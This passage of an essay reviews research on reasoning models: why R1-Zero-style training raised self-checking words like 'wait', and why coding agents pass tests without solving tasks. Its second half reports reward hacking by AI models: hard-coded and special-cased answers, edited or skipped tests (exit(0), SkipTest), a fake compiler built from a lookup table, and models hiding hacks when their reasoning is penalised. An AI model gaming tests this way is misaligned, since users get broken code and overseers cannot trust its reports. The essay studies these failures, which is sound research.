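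Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that these are raw counts. R1-Zero's answers also became much longer during training. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that correct answers averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. Wrong answers lengthened by almost the same factor. If the answers in which DeepSeek counted the ten words grew by a similar amount, those words together became no more frequent per line of text. Length is a less convincing explanation for the increase in "wait", which was almost absent at the start.

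The aha moment may have been sudden partly because DeepSeek changed a setting during training, though. DeepSeek doubled the length limit at about step 8,200 and reports that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. It places the spikes in "wait" only "after step 8000", which is too rough to establish which came first. A connection is plausible because an answer that overran the old limit never reached its final line and so received no reward, which made stopping to re-check risky on a hard problem. The higher limit removed much of that risk. In *Logic-RL*, the study of logic puzzles, reflective words became steadily more common, with no jump.

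The word "wait" also became common too late to explain much of what R1-Zero learned. Early in training, when the model hardly ever wrote it, accuracy on the three easiest of the five levels in MATH reached 90% to 95%, and it stayed there. The rise in AIME accuracy that people often mention together with the aha moment was measured over the whole run, including thousands of steps in which the word was rare.

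### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

If models learn to check their own work during pretraining, base models should already do it. Earlier critics had found reflective words in the output of the base models behind most imitations of R1-Zero, but they had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. Liu and colleagues ran it on the 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt template and found a fair amount of self-reflection. In its answer to a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote the stage direction "awkward silence" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

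Reflection is hard to count. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list of keywords because it gave too many false positives, and kept phrases such as "double-check" and "re-examine". The remaining phrases still gave some false positives. One answer used "check again" in a routine search, in which the model increased a number by one and tested it again. The team therefore also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classify the answers, and counted reflection only where both methods agreed. The phrases varied by model family. Llama models often wrote "think again", while DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues suspect that this is due to differences in pretraining data.

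Training made R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model. To test whether this helped, Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. They sampled 100 answers to each and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

I would expect that comparison to be unkind to reflection, and so would any doctor whose patients are less healthy than the general public.

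A model presumably re-checks more when an attempt is going badly. Re-checking could therefore correct some of those attempts even if, on average, they end up no more accurate than the ones that went smoothly. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection may help during training by making the model explore more, even if it helps little afterwards.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the habit and measuring the effect. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

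Two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received identical reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four behaviours: verification, backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often than even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama did little of either.

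The team then gave the models the missing habits. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown problems under instructions to use particular habits and avoid the others. Each set contained 1,000 training examples, and the team fine-tuned the base models on one set before starting reinforcement learning. These were the main results for Llama:

| Examples used before reinforcement learning | Llama's result after reinforcement learning |
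|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions containing backtracking, alone or with other habits | Large improvement, up to Qwen's level or above |
| Solutions with all four habits but wrong answers | The same as with right answers |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as real reasoning | About 30–35% |

The placeholder text rules out the possibility that Llama only needed more room to write. The wrong solutions are more surprising because they couldn't have taught Llama the answers. Llama must have learned a way of working from them, which reinforcement learning then made effective.

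When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two. Backtracking and verification would be expected to help in Countdown, where a player tries a combination, sees that it misses the target and tries another. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits, so the result may not carry over directly to tasks such as proofs or programming.

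Fine-tuning on Countdown solutions is a narrow intervention, so the team also tried changing the pretraining data. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four habits, and used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on pages with the habits did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

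This is the best causal evidence that re-checking matters, at least for learning to play Countdown. It also suggests why the starting model matters so much. If one answer in a hundred contains a re-check, there will be about five among the 512 answers in each R1-Zero step, and the algorithm can reinforce the ones that succeed. If only one answer in a million does, there will be about five in the entire run.

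Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. It was still checking its attempts, but a word count would miss this because it no longer put the checks into words.

### Tracing "wait" through training

Kou and colleagues asked a narrower, easier question, which was at what stage of training models start using the word "wait". They counted the word in the answers of 120 models, mostly on the MATH-500 problems, and treated fewer than one use per 20,000 tokens as near absence.

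Their main result comes from 18 zero-RL runs on nine base models that lacked the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18. The table gives some of these runs, along with models that acquired the word in other ways:

| Model | Training | Accuracy before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
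| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner (Qwen3-4B) | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

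Some of the gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because a base model can score badly just by mishandling the prompt, as Kou and colleagues note about the 10.8% in the first row. But the word is strikingly rare. Open-Reasoner-Zero used it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the team's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place, and almost all the sentence openers of this kind were "however".

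The Mistral model comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which applied zero-RL to many open base models and reported that reflection emerged during training. It measured reflection with a keyword list and with a language-model judge. The two findings are compatible, since a model can re-check its work without writing "wait".

The word's origin is easier to trace in OLMo-3 because its developers published versions from every stage of training. The word was rare throughout pretraining, at about 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens, and rose to 4.03 during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Zero-RL then multiplied that rate by about 2.5. The published versions show at which stage the word became common, but not which documents were responsible. Among other models, 13 of 14 whose base lacked the word acquired it through fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

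The one exception among the zero-RL runs is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it appeared 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often, and most uses were real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues think the habit was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data, though nobody outside the company that built it knows whether that data contained reasoning traces. When they trained the same base model with their own recipe, accuracy doubled to 84.1% but the word stayed rare. So zero-RL can bring out a word that the base model almost never uses, but not reliably, even when the base model is the same.

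### Reinforcement learning can also remove the word

A base model that already uses "wait" doesn't necessarily use it more after reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with a version of GRPO that had no penalty for drifting from the reference model. The rate of "wait" ended at 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the developers' own run. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, another base model that already used the word, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62 under its developers' zero-RL recipe.

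In another experiment, the team taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The fine-tuned model used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not use the word once in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's answers had been running into the length limit, so the team repeated the experiment with a higher limit, and the word disappeared again.

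In those solutions "wait" only opened sentences, and "Next," would have done as well, so the result suggests that outcome rewards don't favour the word for its own sake. It is weaker evidence about a model that writes "wait" and then re-examines a step.

### Does "wait" follow a mistake?

To find out what the word signals, Kou and colleagues gave a model the opening steps of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error inserted. The model continued from each, and the team recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. For OLMo-3, the results before and after zero-RL were:

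| | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an inserted error (hits) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps (false alarms) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The last two rows use measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well someone notices a signal from how readily they report one:

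d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. A model that wrote "wait" at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ would be zero. A lower c means the model writes the word more readily, whether or not there is an error.

The base model could already tell errors from correct steps to some extent, and reinforcement learning improved this ability considerably. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common, but the connection grew stronger.

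The model also became more likely to say "wait" after a correct step. If one step in 20 is wrong and the rates in the table apply to every step, only about 13% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% for the base model. The rest would interrupt correct work. These interruptions may be worthwhile if an unnecessary check adds only a few lines and a missed error makes the answer wrong.

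The test covers only inserted arithmetic errors, and a model that writes "wait" after one may still fail to correct it. A small human audit gives some further evidence that the change was real. Annotators labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after zero-RL without knowing which version had written them. When the labels were weighted to represent the models' output as a whole, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%.

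One of two language models that judged the same sentences gave the opposite result, a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it marked revisions in the base model's text that the annotators didn't. Gandhi and colleagues and *SimpleRL-Zoo* both relied on language models to label behaviour, so their counts of how often a model verifies or backtracks call for some caution. This doesn't overturn their results, and the priming experiments also measured scores on the game.

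These results don't show how much the extra re-checks contributed to OLMo-3's accuracy. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work in which most reflection after a first answer only confirmed it, and in which blocking words like "wait" did little harm to trained models' performance. The 17 runs without "wait" support this, at least for the word itself, because they show that models can improve enormously without it.

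### A trillion parameters

Kou and colleagues examined only reinforcement learning runs on models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than R1-Zero. Larger models may discover self-verification for themselves, and Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-Zero* that they do. The team, from Renmin University of China and the company Ant Group, applied zero-RL to a base model with 1 trillion parameters. After the first stage of training, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME.

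Tang and colleagues needed a specially designed reward to encourage self-verification and clearly structured answers in a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family. The trillion-parameter model did both without it. They regard this as an instance of the "bitter lesson", the idea that more computation eventually beats methods designed by hand.

However, they illustrate self-verification with a single example and give no rate for either the base model or the trained one. In the example, the model calculates how much liquid a partly filled horizontal tank contains. It compares its result with a standard formula, writes "Wait" before going over an integral again, and finds that everything agrees. The answer is correct and the checks are sensible, but they confirm a result that was already right. (The model also writes that it is "looking up similar problems", which it had no means of doing.)

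Tang and colleagues also trace some of the model's habits to pretraining. It wrote "brain fart" when flagging a possible mistake and "nailed it" when approving a result, and they think these phrases came from internet forums. They describe pretraining as a rigid upper bound on what zero-RL can achieve. Their claim that self-verification emerged spontaneously can be true in the sense that nobody rewarded it directly, but the base model may well have had the habit already. A larger model might have picked up more such habits, or be better at using them in the right place. Counting re-checks in both base models would help to decide.

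### Is amplification a kind of learning?

Tang and colleagues suggest how reinforcement learning could both discover new abilities and build on inherited ones. Early in training, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose, as did its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. That chance then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They call the first phase "discovery", because the model began to solve problems that it had failed even with 1,024 attempts, and the later phase "sharpening", because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

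The boundary between these phases is less clear than their names suggest. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, at least one success in 1,024 attempts is almost certain. The problem would look newly solved, although training had only made the model more likely to solve a problem it could already solve occasionally. Tang and colleagues themselves describe discovery as unlocking abilities that were dormant in the base model.

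This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning invents new ways of reasoning, but calling the effect "only amplification" is too dismissive. A habit that appears once in a hundred attempts is little use to someone who needs an answer now. Reliability also compounds over a long solution. Suppose a solution contains three separate errors, and OLMo-3 reacts to each one independently at the rates in the error test. The base model would react to all three about 10% of the time, and the trained model about 40% of the time. A person who used to check their arithmetic occasionally and now checks it every time has learned something, even if they always knew how to check.

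## Why do coding models write programs that pass the tests without solving the task?

In outcome-reward training, a program that passes its tests earns the full reward even if it doesn't do what the task description asks for. Suppose a model has to write a function that converts whole numbers to Roman numerals, and the tests try it on 4, 9 and 2024. This program passes all three:

```
def to_roman(n):
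    if n == 4:
        return "IV"
    if n == 9:
        return "IX"
    if n == 2024:
        return "MMXXIV"
```

In the crudest form of test special-casing, a program returns the right output for the tested inputs and nothing for any other input, such as 5. More often, a program handles many inputs properly and contains an exception for a test that kept failing. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (the developer's report on the model's safety tests) distinguishes hard-coding, where a program outputs the expected values directly, from special-casing, where the solution isn't general enough. Taucher (2025) quoted the passage on a forum for users of the proof language Lean. This definition of special-casing also covers honest attempts that fall short, which is the main difficulty in measuring the behaviour.

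A model can also edit the tests to match its output, make them stop early, or define a new type of object that counts as equal to anything. All of these are reward hacking, which researchers had seen in simulated agents and evolved programs long before they trained language models with reinforcement learning. A developer can catch edited or skipped tests by restoring the originals and running them again. This check misses special-casing, because the program passes the original tests.

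### How training reinforces a shortcut

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard task. One solves it, two pass by special-casing the tests, and 13 fail. GRPO gives each of the three passing attempts an advantage of about +2.08 and each failure about −0.48. Because the real solution and the two special-cased ones get the same advantage, special-casing receives two-thirds of the positive reinforcement.

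The result depends heavily on how hard the task is. Here are three tasks on which the model special-cases equally often:

| Task | Solved | Special-cased | Failed | Advantage of each pass | Shortcut's share of positive reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 13 | +2.08 | Two-thirds |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 6 | +0.77 | One-fifth |
| Easy | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |

Special-casing the tests earns no extra reward on easy tasks, because an honest attempt would have passed anyway, but it accounts for most of the passing solutions on hard ones. A model that can detect when it is struggling should therefore learn to special-case mainly then.

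The shortcut also carries over from task to task more easily than a real solution does. An algorithm for scheduling trains is of little use for parsing dates, but returning the expected value works wherever the model can find that value. In many training environments the model works as an agent, opening files, editing them and running commands over many steps, so it can often find the expected values in test files or error messages. Updates from thousands of unrelated tasks can then all strengthen the same shortcut.

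The reward doesn't correct this later. Once all 16 attempts at a task pass, every advantage is zero and GRPO leaves the mixture of solutions and shortcuts as it is. But if the two special-cased programs in the hard example fail even one hidden test, the real solution becomes the only success and gets an advantage of +3.87, while the shortcuts get −0.26 like any other failure. The test has to stay hidden, or the model can write a special case for it too.

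### Two shortcuts that spread through a training run

OpenAI's researchers saw a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini pass tests without solving the task during training. The model had to add features to existing software so that all the tests passed. The researchers found many of its shortcuts by having GPT-4o read the model's reasoning traces and actions during training (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

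Two of these shortcuts worked in almost every environment. In one, the agent exploited a bug that let it call `exit(0)`, a command that ends a program, before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception called `SkipTest` from ordinary code, which made the testing software skip the evaluation. Baker and colleagues report that once general shortcuts like these appeared, training quickly reinforced them until they affected nearly every environment. Each time, the team fixed the bug and the rate of cheating fell sharply.

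The agent also found shortcuts that worked only on particular problems. It wrote programs that opened the test files while running and extracted the expected values. Where the tests covered little, it wrote stubs, placeholder functions with no real content. It decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. It created its own version of pandas, a widely used data library, to replace the functions that checked its work. In one trace, the model wrote that the tests checked only a certain function and that a real implementation would be hard, then considered how to "fudge" it by making a function called `verify` always return true.

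In a separate experiment, the team trained a less advanced agent in environments where it could edit the tests, despite instructions not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed at the end of the attempt but failed after they restored the original tests. The proportion of cheating solutions rose steadily during training. This method would miss programs with hard-coded answers, but the team found on inspection that editing the tests was the easiest exploit for the agent to learn. The shortcut a model learns seems to depend a good deal on which shortcuts are easy in its environment, and a model can still special-case the tests after a developer locks the test files.

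### Special cases in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic described special-casing in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), a month before OpenAI's paper. The model occasionally returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution. Less often, it changed a test to match its output.

The model usually started by trying several general solutions, running the tests and debugging the code when the tests failed. It sometimes added special cases, but only after repeated failures, particularly when it couldn't devise a complete solution, when the tests conflicted with one another, or when unusual inputs didn't fit a general approach. The arithmetic above predicts this pattern, since special-casing earns the most reward on tasks that the model can't solve.

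The model also often labelled its special cases with comments such as "special case for test XYZ", which someone trying to hide a hard-coded answer would be unlikely to write. Human programmers write similar comments beside their own workarounds, so the model may have learned both the workaround and the label from them. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, it gives the model no reason to drop the label.

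Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It found the pattern by running automated classifiers over training transcripts. User testing had missed it because special-casing was rare in normal use and mostly occurred after many failed attempts. Anthropic reduced the behaviour before releasing the model but didn't eliminate it, and advised customers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing a single file. The card gives no rates from before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the training increased the behaviour.

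### Tests that no correct program can pass

A program that passes its tests but fails in use may be the result of a shortcut or an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task. In one problem, a function has to count certain integers between 10 and 20. The correct answer is 2, but the test was changed to expect 3. A correct program fails this test, so an agent that passes must have violated the task description. Agents were told to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a wrong test.

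The team altered two existing benchmarks in this way. LiveCodeBench contains self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench contains faults in real software projects. In one version of each, a single expected value was wrong. In the other, an added test contradicted an existing one. GPT-5 passed the following shares of these impossible tasks:

| Benchmark | One wrong expected value | Two contradictory tests |
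|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 76% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.9% | 1% |

The gap between the benchmarks is very large, but they differ in more than their puzzles. On SWE-bench the agents had several tools and worked across many files, while on LiveCodeBench they had no tools.

Special-casing accounted for only some of the passes. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including programs that counted how often the tests had called them and changed their answers based on the count. When a single expected value was wrong, OpenAI's models special-cased most of the time, probably because one exception is enough to satisfy one wrong test. If two tests expect different answers to the same input, one exception can't satisfy both, so the agent needs a more elaborate method.

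The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them to implement the description and leave the tests alone. When the prompt told them to stop and explain, o3's rate fell to 33% and GPT-5's to 1%. The change had no significant effect on how well the models solved the original problems. On SWE-bench, where the prompt already contained this instruction, Zhong and colleagues also let agents hand faulty tasks to a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

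So GPT-5 can often recognise that a test is wrong and act accordingly. Its shortcuts on these tasks seem to depend on what it infers the user wants when the tests and the description disagree, and aren't failures to understand the problem.

### Problems that an agent can solve

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the shortcuts in ImpossibleBench consist of correcting a wrong test, which breaks the instructions but is arguably what a user would want. They argue that reward hacking is more worrying when the problem has an honest solution, as most problems in their own benchmark do.

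The researchers took 154 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench and gave each agent a folder containing the problem, the tests and the program that runs them. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers secretly held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, to catch programs that passed only the visible ones. Language models also judged each program, and a person reviewed the suspicious cases.

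In nine of the problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. For some of these, an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding. Gabor and colleagues therefore reported them separately:

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded tests, 145 ordinary problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution, 145 ordinary problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
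| Hard-coded tests, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The last row represents only four, three and two problems, so the ranking of the agents means little. The contrast with the first row is much more informative, because the three agents together hard-coded four times in 435 attempts on ordinary problems and nine times in 27 on ambiguous ones.

The heuristic solutions are harder to classify. One program solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for large ones, since that answer was usually right. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but not reward hacking, because it may be the best an agent can do in the time available. Three of Claude's heuristic programs passed even the hidden tests, so hidden tests don't reliably separate general solutions from heuristic ones.

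Some of Claude's hard-coded programs, however, failed even the visible tests, because Claude had hard-coded the answers to only a few of them. Sometimes it then attempted a real solution. Because these shortcuts didn't pass the tests, hard-coding looks more like a habit here than a calculated way of gaming them.

### The compiler that could not compile

Larger projects leave more room between the tests and the task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to build 30 complete systems, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check features one at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features, as real users would, without adding any new requirements. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as a gap:

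gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The most striking gap between visible and held-out test results came from OpenAI's agent Codex, which had to write a compiler for C, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its submission looked up each incoming program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

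Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But the search program managing the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler in favour of the table. The model's parameters didn't change during this experiment, but selection by test score still favoured the shortcut, as it can in training.

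Cases like this were rare. The most common failure was what Zhao and colleagues call feature isolation. In one database project, an agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but the parts didn't share information, so a query that used all three failed. The database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking the reward here, but the 65-point gap on their measure is about two-thirds as large as the gap for a fake compiler.

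The gap tended to grow with project size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler. Extra tests seem to help when an agent can build the right program but has no incentive to, and do little when it can't.

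### Learned shortcut or failure to generalise?

More capable models generally cheated more often in ImpossibleBench, with some exceptions among the Claude models, but weaker models had the larger gaps in SpecBench. These results are compatible if the benchmarks mostly measure different things. An agent can pass an impossible test only by taking a shortcut, and finding one takes some skill. In SpecBench, an agent can get a large gap just by failing to make the parts of a big program work together, which happens more often with weaker models.

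To show that training teaches the shortcut, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with published weights. They trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that allowed reward hacking, then tested it on ImpossibleBench tasks it hadn't trained on. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, but only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks.

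The team also tried to prevent this by training some copies of the model, before the coding stage, to follow written principles, one of which was never to game an evaluation. Those copies still learned to hack the coding tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the principles during the coding stage didn't reduce the hacking. But they hacked less than the original model on single-question writing tasks, which looked nothing like the coding environments.

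Zhao and colleagues cite two further results consistent with this. In one benchmark of agents with tools, exploit rates rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), cheating in just 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough to cause severe hacking during later reinforcement learning. Like the habit of re-checking, the shortcut can be rare, but it has to occur occasionally before training can amplify it.

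There is also plenty of evidence for ordinary failure to generalise. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 successful attempts by recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent looked for requirements in the task description that the program might violate, and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a reviewing agent agreed that the description required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the attempts violated their task's requirements. The figure ranged from 7.6% on the human-checked SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long projects.

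Two of these programs show how different the violations can be. One task required compressed data smaller than a baseline, and the official test compared only the lengths. The agent cut the data off one byte below the baseline, which ruined the file. Another task involved assigning values to parts of a list, and the agent's program went wrong when the new values came from the list itself. The official tests didn't cover that case, and a careful human could easily have missed it too. The 34.4% includes both kinds of violation, so it is an upper bound on the rate of shortcuts that this method detects, but a poor estimate of their actual rate.

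*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports an automated review of a large set of training data, which found overfitting to the visible tests in 30% of a model's attempts during training. These attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. But a model probably overfits more on hard tasks, and GRPO compares attempts only with others at the same task. If overfitted attempts pass half the time on tasks where other attempts pass one time in five, training will reinforce them, even though their pass rate is below the overall average. The published figures don't separate the tasks by difficulty, so they can't show whether training reinforced overfitting.

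Deliberate special-casing is therefore partly a learned behaviour, and models resort to it mainly when passing the tests honestly is difficult or impossible. Most programs that pass their tests without meeting the description seem to be incomplete rather than fraudulent. The reward partly explains these too. A database that passes the tests gets the same reward whether or not its features work together, so training gives the model no incentive to finish the program.

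### Rates in newer models

The reward hacking rates that Anthropic reports for its models fell sharply during 2025. Gabor and colleagues quote figures from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card for coding tasks that Anthropic considered prone to reward hacking. A classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts and hidden tests caught 5%, but both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic hasn't published the tasks and gives few details of the classifier, but Gabor and colleagues found a similarly low rate for Sonnet 4.5 on their own problems, 0%. The evaluation organisation METR found reward hacking in 18 of GPT-5's 789 attempts (2.3%) at tasks more complex than programming puzzles.

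In the May 2026 version of their study, Gabor and colleagues added newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still stood out for reward hacking on ordinary problems, and the rate declined among Anthropic's later reasoning models. But across all developers, they found no significant trend over time.

They interpret the decline cautiously because the problems stayed the same while the models improved. A model that can solve a puzzle doesn't need to special-case it, so the behaviour may have moved to harder tasks. A fairer comparison would choose problems for each model so that all the models solve theirs equally often, for example one time in ten, and then compare how often they special-case them.

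### Penalising the shortcut

The Qwen Team tested a direct remedy. It penalised attempts in which the model took a suspicious route to a solution, such as looking up the original fix online, and updated the list of suspicious routes as training went on. These are the averages for two versions of the model on three variants of SWE-bench:

| Result | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a listed shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
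| Passed with a listed shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the penalty passed more tests but solved far fewer tasks legitimately. Late in training, its legitimate solutions declined sharply while its total passes stayed high. The penalty evidently redirected much of the training towards real solutions. However, the same system both penalised and counted shortcuts, so any shortcut missing from its list would appear in the table as a legitimate pass.

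Training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning may only teach it to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run of this kind. Talk of hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

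## Why do reasoning traces grow long and full of doubt?

Reasoning models also re-check their work even on trivial problems. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked a small model "1+1=?". The model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, repeatedly questioned its answer.

A hard problem may need a lot of working, so a long trace isn't necessarily a fault. Researchers can estimate how much of a trace is verbose hedging by counting words of doubt such as "wait" and "however", re-checks made after the model has reached its answer, or tokens generated on questions the model always gets right. Each count is imperfect because, for example, a "wait" may introduce a real correction, and a re-check that confirms an answer may still have been worth making.

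*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem, looked at models similar to OpenAI's o1. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, cites it for the finding that reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, with very little gain in accuracy.

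More recent measurements suggest how much of a trace a model can do without. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, took three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs and gave them further reinforcement learning that discouraged unusually long answers to easy questions. These are their results on the MATH-500 problems, from runs that also capped answers at about 4,000 tokens during training:

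| Model size | Average tokens, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5,483 → 1,249 | 84.0% → 89.2% |
| 7 billion | 4,026 → 1,008 | 92.2% → 93.4% |
| 32 billion | 3,557 → 861 | 94.3% → 94.5% |

The models wrote about three-quarters less text at every size, and accuracy didn't fall. Some of the reduction may come from the models getting better at mathematics, but that is less likely for the largest model, whose accuracy hardly changed.

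### Does longer reasoning solve more problems?

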